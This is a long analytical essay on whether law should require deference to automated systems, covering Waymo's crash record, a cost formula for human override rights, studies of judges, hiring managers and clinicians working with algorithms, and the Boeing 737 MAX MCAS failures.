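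If nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo car, the formula would give 3 divided by 271.3 million, or 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA (2026) puts the American average for 2025 at 1.10, and its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. Even a record with no deaths would not quite show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than average. The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths rather than crashed vehicles.

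Waymo's published count for 271.3 million miles includes three crashes in the "serious injury or death" category, so at most three crashes were fatal, leaving aside any for which Waymo has no police report. The count is therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate anywhere from zero to about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the upper figure is close to the national average.

To show a reduction of at least 80 per cent, the fleet would need to drive about 1.36 billion miles without a death. But a fleet that was 80 per cent safer would average three deaths over that distance, so it would almost certainly have to drive much further. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and have added about 3.5 million a week since then in the same four cities. At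 that pace they would reach 1.36 billion miles in about 2032, though the fleet is growing.

There are other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Deaths would be unlikely to stay the same if serious crashes fell by 95 per cent. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These arguments would fail only if the software had a rare fault that tended to kill people. A few hundred million miles of driving might not reveal such a fault, which is a bigger worry for a compulsory system than for an optional taxi service.

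### Where the evidence stops

The figures describe surface streets in five warm metropolitan areas without appreciable snow. Waymo has too few freeway miles to report them separately. Waymo says that using local human crash rates accounts for many differences in driving conditions, and this is largely right for its present cities. But it does not make the results apply to winter driving in a city like Minneapolis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026), the paper behind the institute's study, limits its results to the vehicles studied.

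Waymo's cars have had fewer insurance claims than human-driven cars, and their newness explains little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages. Compared with only human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

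A harder objection to dismiss is that many driverless cars crash with no passengers aboard, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed the federal reports from all self-driving companies and found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving a driverless car, against 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent and removed about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes. That is a good answer to the charge that the cars only appear to drive well.

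Waymo's crash rate per mile does not settle how a ban on human driving would work out, because a taxi has to travel empty between passengers and a private car usually does not. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crash rate per mile with a passenger would be 36 per cent of the human rate instead of 18. Waymo says its service would have to raise total mileage by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That calculation is wrong and partly understates Waymo's case. At 18 per cent of the human rate, more than five Waymo miles could replace each human mile before injury crashes increased. However, a Waymo trip that replaces a train journey adds some risk from the first mile.

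Waymo keeps changing its software, so the 271.3 million miles combine the records of many versions, some no longer in use. Waymo says that most of the miles are recent and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' systems when studying automatic braking. It also tests each release before using it. But a law that banned human driving because of one version's record would still apply after later versions replaced it.

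A shared fault can also affect every car at once. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, and no software update can make them all worse at once. The Poisson intervals above assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for shared faults.

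A large fleet reveals common faults quickly. At 3.5 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would normally have two or three injury crashes a week. A faulty update that made them crash as often as human drivers would raise that to about 13, and the company would notice within a week or two. But it would take years to notice an update that doubled a very low death rate.

Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers omits some harms. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car's behaviour may have contributed, because police records of human crashes also omit untouched vehicles. Although this treats both sides alike, it could hide a difference if driverless cars more often brake or stop in ways that cause other drivers to collide. The comparison also excludes harms that don't involve a crash, such as a stalled taxi holding up an ambulance.

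Regulators also depend heavily on the companies for information. Waymo volunteers its mileage but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates. The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car hit the other vehicle, but when Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions, it identified only seven of these. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Legislators would have to make mileage reports compulsory before requiring automation.

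### The careful and competent driver

Waymo compares its cars with the human drivers actually on the road, including drunk, exhausted and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for predicting how many injuries the cars will prevent, but British law sets a more demanding standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles for deciding which vehicles may legally drive themselves. The principles must aim to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than it would otherwise be.

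The phrase resembles the test for the offence of careless driving, which is whether someone drove below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The phrase describes how people ought to drive, so it is harder to measure than average driving. Police record many crashes in which a driver had been drinking, but nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive without crashing, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulations but says it lacks the mileage data to turn that model into a crash benchmark.

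A rough calculation shows how much the stricter standard might matter. Suppose that dangerous drivers do 10 per cent of the driving and have half the injury crashes. The rest do 90 per cent of the driving and have the other half, so their crash rate is 56 per cent of the average. Waymo's is 18 per cent of the average, or about a third of theirs. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if the dangerous drivers, still doing 10 per cent of the driving, had about 84 per cent of all injury crashes, which is hard to believe. Waymo would probably meet the British standard for injuries in its present cities, though not necessarily on British roads and in British weather.

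Unlike the first part, the second part of the British test depends on what the automated cars replace. A car as safe as a careful driver could still make the roads less safe if it drew passengers away from buses, or much safer if it replaced only the worst drivers.

### Permitting, requiring and forbidding

The British standard determines only whether a vehicle may drive itself. Laws requiring self-driving technology or banning people from driving would need different evidence.

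| Legal rule | Main comparison | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permit driverless cars | The people who would otherwise drive | Acceptable risk to others on the road; a way to stop the service |
| Require the technology | The best cheaper safety equipment | Cost, and results from several manufacturers |
| Forbid human driving | Careful drivers in well-equipped cars | Deaths, all relevant roads and weather, access, and a fallback |

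The case for permitting self-driving cars is strong in Waymo's present cities. Passengers choose the service, other road users face less risk of injury, and regulators can suspend it if the record worsens. Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument works well for permitting self-driving cars, because mistakes there are easier to reverse than mistakes in restricting human driving.

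Requiring self-driving technology in every new car has to be worth the cost. A car driven 12,000 miles a year for 15 years covers 180,000 miles. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, that means about 0.002 deaths per car. If the technology prevented 80 per cent of these deaths, and each life was valued at the transport department's figure of $11.6 million, it would be worth spending about $18,000 per car to prevent deaths, before discounting future benefits. Preventing injuries would justify spending more. But self-driving cars have not yet driven enough miles to confirm the 80 per cent figure. Automatic emergency braking, which costs far less, would also provide part of the benefit anyway, so the calculation should count only what self-driving technology adds to a new car that already has such braking.

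Banning human driving requires the most evidence because it removes the alternative to automated cars. Waymo's cars can drive without supervision only in certain places and conditions, and IIHS notes that no existing vehicle can do so everywhere. A general ban would therefore leave many people without a lawful way to travel by car. It would also make human driving a weaker fallback, since a recall of automated cars would strand passengers in a city where few people had driven for years.

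A ban on human driving would in one respect require simpler evidence than a duty to obey an automated system. Deciding whether pilots should have to obey a collision warning requires knowing how often the warning is right when the pilot disagrees. A driverless taxi has no driver to disagree, so a ban would replace human drivers with automated ones, and the right comparison is between their overall crash rates.

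### Arguments over restricting human driving

The best argument for a restriction is that drivers endanger people who have not agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the driver's enjoyment. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injure cyclists, or 143 fewer in all. States also make driving conditional by testing drivers and taking away licences. On this view, human driving would become something like smoking in a restaurant, which people once regarded as a personal choice.

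Supporters can also argue that human drivers keep automated cars from being as safe as they could be. About 88 of the 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and Waymo had only 48 per cent fewer of these than human drivers would have had. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. Much of the remaining harm therefore involves someone else hitting a Waymo car, and automating the other car would reduce it. But better automatic braking in the other car would also reduce it, without banning anyone from driving.

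The case for requiring people to defer to automation is stronger in aviation, because a pilot who disobeys a collision warning can make the other aircraft's escape manoeuvre fail. Waymo's cars achieved their safety results in traffic full of human drivers, so they do not depend on everyone else giving up control. Each person who switches to a self-driving car makes the roads safer whether or not others do, so there is much less reason to force people to switch.

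The most familiar objection to banning human driving is that it would restrict liberty. This is a weak defence of dangerous driving, since the right to take risks does not normally include imposing them on pedestrians. The objection is stronger when it concerns dependence on the companies that operate self-driving cars. A person who may not drive needs a company's permission to travel by car, and that company can record every journey, raise its prices or close the person's account. Regulators could limit these powers by requiring operators to serve everyone and restricting what data they keep about passengers, but a ban passed before such rules existed would give operators a great deal of control.

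Cheap driverless cars would greatly help people who are blind or too frail to drive, but a ban on human driving would hurt someone who has an old pickup truck, lives 50 miles from the nearest town, and might not have a driverless service for decades. Limiting the ban to new cars would spare existing owners, but the older cars with the poorest protection would stay on the road longest.

These objections are much weaker against narrower rules. A city could reserve a few busy streets for driverless vehicles and public transport after driverless vehicles had performed well locally for several years, as cities already close streets to cars. It could require taxi fleets to automate before private motorists have to, because fleets can report their mileage and replace their vehicles quickly. If snow or a software fault stopped the service, the city could readmit human drivers, as long as most residents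 still knew how to drive.

Other measures could target the drivers who cause the most harm. Courts can already order drink-drivers to fit a device that prevents the engine from starting until they pass a breath test. Drivers with repeated speeding offences could have to use cars that enforce the limit. The assumption used earlier was that 10 per cent of driving accounts for half of injury crashes. If so, moving only that 10 per cent to cars with Waymo's record would reduce injury crashes by about 48 per cent and leave the rest of driving alone. Moving all driving to such cars would reduce them by 82 per cent. However, no court could identify every dangerous driver in advance.

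Driverless taxis also make existing penalties easier to impose. In Britain, a driver who collects 12 penalty points is normally banned from driving for at least six months, but a court may reduce or waive the ban if it would cause exceptional hardship, such as the loss of a job. That plea should succeed less often when the driver can afford to take a driverless taxi to work.

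## The right to override a machine

A ban on human driving would take the person out of the decision, but most rules of deference leave someone at the controls or at a desk who can see the machine's output and may think it wrong. Whether the law should let that person override the machine depends on how often each of them errs and how much harm each kind of error does.

### When an override right helps

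Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *c* the chance that a person catches and corrects an error, and *f* the false override rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. Let *L*₁ be the loss from an uncorrected error and *L*₂ the loss from a false override.

If nobody may override the machine, the average loss per decision is *m* × *L*₁. If a person may, the errors that slip through cost *m* × (1 − *c*) × *L*₁ and the false overrides cost (1 − *m*) × *f* × *L*₂. The right to override therefore helps if

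*m* × *c* × *L*₁ > (1 − *m*) × *f* × *L*₂

The left side is the loss that overrides prevent and the right side is the loss that they cause. Suppose the machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the person catches 60 per cent of its errors but also rejects 5 per cent of its correct outputs. Over 10,000 decisions:

| | No override | Override allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors left uncorrected | 100 | 40 |
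| False overrides | 0 | 495 |
| Total loss if both cost 1 | 100 | 535 |
| Total loss if an uncorrected error costs 10 | 1,000 | 895 |

If a false override does as much harm as an uncorrected error, the override right makes the total loss more than five times as large, because the person has 9,900 chances to reject a correct output and only 100 to fix a wrong one. If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm, the right reduces the total loss by about a tenth. The right breaks even when an uncorrected error does 8.25 times as much harm as a false override.

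Dividing both sides shows that *c*/*f* must exceed (1 − *m*)/*m* multiplied by *L*₂/*L*₁. The ratio *c*/*f* measures how well the person tells wrong outputs from right ones, and in the example it is 12. If the losses are equal, a ratio of 12 is high enough only when the machine errs more than 7.7 per cent of the time. A sensible override rule can therefore become harmful just because the machine has improved.

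When the losses are equal, the test also requires more than half of all overrides to be right. In the example, only 60 of 555 (11 per cent) are. A regulator can estimate this share by examining only the overrides, but measuring *c* requires finding the errors that nobody noticed.

The formula assumes that every case is equally likely to go wrong, but errors tend to cluster, for instance after a sensor fails. A person who can recognise those conditions faces an *m* much higher than the average. The formula also leaves out the cost of the person's time.

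### Judges and hiring managers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A program scored the risk that each defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those in which the program recommended detention.

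That 18 per cent includes both good and bad overrides, so it is not *f*. Researchers cannot simply count the bad ones, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's nearly random assignment of judges. Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved if released. They could then estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the program had chosen whom to release, keeping each judge's release rate the same to separate skill from leniency.

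Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent could have done better by flipping a coin. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent beat the program. They resembled their colleagues in politics and experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the program did not use, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts.

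*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes the first randomised field trial of such a program, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, yet made about as many errors as judges without them. This is consistent with the result from Angelova and colleagues, who compared judges who had advice with the advice alone. A good program may achieve little if judges override it in the wrong cases.

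*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but the 445 managers could still make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a green one. Workers in these jobs stayed a median of 99 days, so turnover was a major concern for the firms. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. When managers passed over applicants for a red one and hired them later, those applicants stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red one did.

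Hoffman and colleagues had records of hires but not of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined offers would look like one who had ignored the test. The pattern held when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely. They also found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive while they stayed.

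### Staff who noticed faulty scores

The best evidence for override rights comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A program there scores each family's risk from 1 to 20 to help child welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. It flagged the riskiest calls as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. For some time after its launch in 2016, the program miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores.

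De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff had dismissed 34 per cent of all calls flagged as mandatory, but 43 per cent of those flagged by mistake, so they were somewhat better than chance at spotting wrong flags. With those figures as *f* and *c*, the right to dismiss a flagged call would help, at equal losses, only if more than about 44 per cent of the flags were wrong. This measure is too harsh on the staff, because even a correctly calculated score only estimates the danger to a child, and the staff had also heard the caller.

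Staff did better when scores were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60 per cent of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

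De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff could consult the original records and had learned the job before the program was in use. Both conditions probably matter a lot. A judge who overrides a sound program on a hunch has much less to go on than a hotline worker who can see that the program has missed a family's history. New staff who have only worked with the scores may not do as well.

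### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. It performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and 0.46 better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI.

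In one experiment, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. To lower the AI's accuracy by four points, participants must have rejected at least 5 per cent of its correct answers. With photographs of birds, in the same experiment, participants alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90, so participants must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. People who are good at a task also seem to be good at knowing when to disagree with the machine. Unfortunately, legislators are most likely to consider requiring deference where the machine is better than the people.

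Explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence, which many oversight rules call for, made no significant difference on average.

Medical experiments measure *c* and *f* more directly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time with a correct suggestion and 19.8 per cent with a wrong one. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The inexperienced readers thus departed from correct suggestions at about the same rate as they corrected wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the experienced readers' disagreement did more good than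 harm, but only because 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. If fewer than about 28 per cent had been wrong, it would have done more harm than good.

A real system may be wrong far less often than that. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the AI and 91.7 per cent with it. That gain shows that the AI helped the pathologists, but not that their power to override it improved accuracy. They were still wrong in 8.3 per cent of readings when they used the AI. If the AI alone would have been wrong less often, the pathologists introduced more errors by overriding it than they corrected.

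A wrong diagnosis normally does the patient the same harm whether it comes from the machine or from a doctor who overruled it. It is therefore reasonable to count the two kinds of error equally in diagnosis, which makes *L*₁ and *L*₂ about the same.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors using AI outperformed doctors with conventional resources. The researchers could not show that doctors using AI outperformed the AI working alone. A pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

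An AI can also withhold its output when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports how often clinicians made the right treatment decision in cases that the AI got wrong. They were right 62 per cent of the time alone, 50 per cent after seeing the AI's output, and 55 per cent when the AI could withhold uncertain outputs. Withholding recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it also increased false negatives.

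### Criticisms of oversight rules

These results are a problem for laws that rely on human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes officials too willing to adopt bad programs. The blame for failures then falls on a junior employee who had little power over the system.

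Green is especially critical of guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the machine too often. Arithmetic supports this criticism, because if a machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time and an official overrides 10 per cent of its outputs to prove independence, at least nine in ten of those overrides are mistaken.

Green would instead require an agency to justify each program in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. This is a better test than merely checking that a person is involved. But advance approval would not have caught the fault in Allegheny County, which arose when the program ran on live data. An agency needs people with the power to correct individual cases as well as to reject the program.

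Crootof and colleagues describe a similar mistake, which they call the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator notices something the machine does badly, adds a person who does it well, and assumes the pair will have the strengths of both. But the pair has problems of its own, such as a confusing handover or a person who has stopped paying attention.

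Crootof and colleagues also list reasons for keeping a person involved that have little to do with accuracy. The person may justify the decision, respect the dignity of whoever is subject to it, take responsibility, or slow the process down. The override formula leaves out these benefits. Someone facing jail may reasonably want a hearing before a human even if the program predicts better. But a legislature that keeps a judge for that reason should say so, because a judge can hear the case and explain the decision without unlimited power to change it.

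Woods, by contrast, argues in *Robophobia* that people distrust machines too much and routinely choose humans who perform worse. For example, patients in several studies preferred a human provider even when told that the machine was more effective. The evidence on cars is weaker. Woods compares Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with driver assistance switched on to a national figure of one per 492,000. But a person was supervising the Teslas, and the two figures may not cover the same roads or kinds of crash.

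The bail and hiring studies support Woods, since most of those judges and managers rejected advice that was better than their own judgement. The mammogram test supports the opposite worry, that people trust machines too much. Too much distrust raises *f*, too much trust lowers *c*, and someone who can't tell good outputs from bad will make both errors. A campaign to make people trust machines more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other.

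Advice can also change decisions without changing what anyone believes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for judges. A judge who releases someone on a program's advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

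### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Behind the legal question is a philosophical one about whether the verdict of a machine more reliable than you should replace your own reasons or be added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the view that it should replace them AI preemptionism. The main argument for this view comes from older work on human authorities by Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if an authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement will sometimes lead you away from its answer and make you less accurate overall.

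Lange rejects this view. A machine may lack a fact that the person has, and it shows few signs of doubt when it is failing. It may also give no reasons, so a doctor who sets aside a medical argument in favour of its answer is left with no argument at all. On Lange's alternative, the total evidence view, the output is a strong reason to be weighed with the others. People should defer by default but hold back in four situations:

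- The question lies outside the area in which the machine has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same error.
- An equally reliable person or machine disagrees with it.
- The person has independent evidence that the machine plausibly did not consider.

The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. In the first worked example, the person objects to 60 per cent of the machine's wrong outputs and 5 per cent of its right ones, so when that person disagrees, the chance that the machine is wrong rises from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. If wrongly following the machine and wrongly overriding it cause equal losses, someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would still follow it. The views lead to different decisions only when the person's evidence is unusually strong, as when a hotline worker can see that the program has recorded no earlier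 reports about a family that has had six.

The total evidence view is more convincing as an account of what to believe, but it requires people to weigh evidence well. Lange's fourth condition is particularly easy to abuse, because nearly any bail judge could claim to have information that the program lacked, and most judges who acted on such information made worse decisions. Preemption is a cruder rule, but it suits people who can't tell when their own judgment is better than the system's.

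Law can avoid part of this dilemma because it can require people to follow a machine's instruction without requiring them to believe it is right. A pilot may be certain that a resolution advisory is unnecessary, follow it anyway and report the fault after landing. Engineers can then use the pilot's judgement to improve the machine, even though that judgement did not decide the encounter. Reporting faults also keeps the pilot thinking, which partly answers Lange's concern that deference will erode expertise.

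### Legal designs for overrides

The strictest design allows no override. It suits decisions in which people are bad at telling when the machine is wrong and a wrong output does limited harm, such as stopping a train needlessly. Washington's Metro moved towards this design when it began disabling a button that operators had misused. A machine with no override needs a reliable way to detect its own faults, because people cannot act on them in time.

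A second design suspends the ordinary rule in an emergency. Under the US aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3(b), a pilot in command may deviate from the general operating rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can demand a written report afterwards. The nuclear equivalent, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications only when public health and safety immediately require it and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

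Both provisions permit departures from rules, including rules against interfering with an automatic system, though neither mentions machines. In terms of the formula, they limit the override to cases where *m* is probably far above its average and *L*₁ is very large. The nuclear rule is tighter, which makes sense because control room staff usually have more time than pilots, and there is usually more than one qualified person in the room.

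An emergency clause does not prevent mistaken overrides, because people who misread a situation may sincerely believe they must act. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as designed. The operators cut back the flow because an instrument led them to think the system held too much water, and about half the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still adopted the emergency clause in 1983. It was right to allow overrides despite this one accident, since no set of specifications can cover every failure.

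Some rules allow an override in one direction only. Reactor operators can shut a reactor down by hand at any time, but they may not freely block an automatic shutdown. Allegheny County's staff could add an investigation on their own authority but needed a supervisor to drop a flagged one. A one-way rule limits the harm from mistaken overrides, because the only mistake it allows is an unnecessary precaution. Suppose a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a needless precaution. If the machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the person catches 60 per cent of its errors, the right to override would reduce total harm even if the person also rejected 60 per cent of the machine's correct outputs.

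One-way rules are probably the most useful of these designs, but they work only when one direction is clearly safer, as with a reactor. The safer direction is much less clear when a family is under investigation. Detaining a defendant may also look cautious to a judge who fears criticism, but the defendant may lose a job and a home as a result.

The law could also allow any override but require recorded reasons. Having to give reasons should discourage casual disagreement. But if it discourages good and bad overrides equally, it reduces the gains from the good ones and the losses from the bad ones in the same proportion, so a harmful override right becomes less harmful without becoming useful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found a similar pattern with electoral scrutiny in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow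 recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. The stronger argument for requiring recorded reasons is that a reviewer can check them.

Later review could then restrict the discretion of people who use it badly and leave it to those who use it well. This is attractive because a tenth of the judges in the bail study beat the program. But the average judge made only about 110 overrides in three and a half years, so a court might need several years to tell skill from luck. A reviewer must also sample the outputs that nobody challenged, or missed errors will never show up. Review that begins only when the affected person complains is weaker still because, as Green notes, people must find out about a wrong decision and fight it after it has already harmed them.

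All these designs also depend on what the override lets a person do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish someone who can only stop a machine from someone who can supply a different answer. Stopping takes less skill, because a person may recognise that something is wrong without knowing what would be right. But it works only where stopping is safe, and Chiodo and colleagues warn that such a passive role can make people tired and reluctant to intervene. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its crew must be able to take over from a faulty system and keep flying.

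### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when people can't override a machine. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. During manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down if the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

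The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for angle of attack, but its MCAS flight-control software used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a reading that was far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, although neither aircraft was close to stalling. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

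No law required the crews to defer to MCAS, and the emergency rule in American law would have protected any pilot who overrode it. But the crews lacked an effective way to override it. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. To keep it off, the crew had to use two cutout switches, which also cut electric power to the trim, so they then had to adjust the trim by turning a wheel by hand.

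Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. It assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and follow an existing procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of this assumption had left out the many other alerts that a failed sensor could set off.

The results varied with the crew. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flying the same aircraft with the same fault used the cutout switches and landed safely. The next day, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times but never switched it off. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but at high speed they could not turn the wheel by hand. Flight data suggest they then restored electric power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

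An average error rate would have made this override look unimportant, because sensors seldom fail and MCAS seldom activated. But once the sensor had failed, MCAS made the same error every time it activated. An uncorrected error could destroy the aircraft, whereas wrongly disabling MCAS would only have made it handle a little differently near a stall. Because the losses were so unequal, even a very rare fault justified a quick and obvious override.

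Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. In November 2020, an FAA airworthiness directive required new software with three main changes to MCAS before the aircraft could return to service in the United States. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by too much, which lowers *m*. It activates only once for each high reading instead of repeatedly. It never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column, so any remaining error should no longer be fatal. The FAA also required an alert for disagreeing sensors, revised emergency procedures and simulator training, all of which should raise *c*. The European regulator, which cleared the aircraft in January 2021, also let crews silence a false stall warning that might distract them.

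The software still has only two sensors to compare. It can detect when they disagree but not which one is right, so in that case it switches MCAS off and the pilots fly without it.

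## Machine outputs that bind officials and courts

Investigators could tell that MCAS was wrong because flight data showed that neither aircraft was close to a stall. No such measurement can show that an official was wrong to refuse someone a disability benefit. That decision depends on how ill the person is, how much work the law expects from someone that ill, and who should get the benefit of any doubt, so people who agree on all the medical facts may still disagree on the result.

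The safety argument for deference is weaker when a machine decides about a person's rights. The passengers of two converging aircraft all want to avoid a collision, but two patients who need the same donated liver want opposite outcomes. A benefits office or a court also has weeks to consider an objection, whereas a pilot has seconds, and the person affected is normally entitled to reasons. But officials often disagree about similar cases, so a rule that binds them all may be fairer than letting the outcome depend on who hears the case. The law has bound officials and courts with fixed formulas, computed rankings and presumptions that a computer is right.

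### A table that decides disability claims

The US Social Security system pays disability benefits only to people who can do neither their old job nor any other substantial work that exists in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. Before 1978, an expert usually testified at each hearing about whether suitable jobs existed, and critics complained that similar claimants got different answers. The government replaced this testimony with a published table, known as the grid, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler, Secretary of Health and Human Services v. Campbell* (1983) upheld. The agency's hearing judge applies it in three steps:

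1. The judge decides how heavy a job the claimant can still do, from sedentary to very heavy.
2. The judge puts the claimant's age, education and work experience into categories.
3. The judge finds the row that matches, and the row directs whether the claimant is disabled.

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back, was 52 and had a limited education. The judge found that she could still do "light work", which can involve lifting 20 pounds, and the table then required a finding that she was not disabled. It would have entitled her to benefits if the judge had found she could do only sedentary work.

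The Court held that Campbell was entitled to a hearing on what she could do, because that was particular to her. The jobs that exist in the country are the same for every claimant, so the Court allowed the agency to settle that question once by regulation, after testing the facts in a public procedure, instead of arguing about it at more than a quarter of a million hearings a year. If a claimant showed that no row of the table described her accurately, the judge had to consider her particular limitations instead of applying the table.

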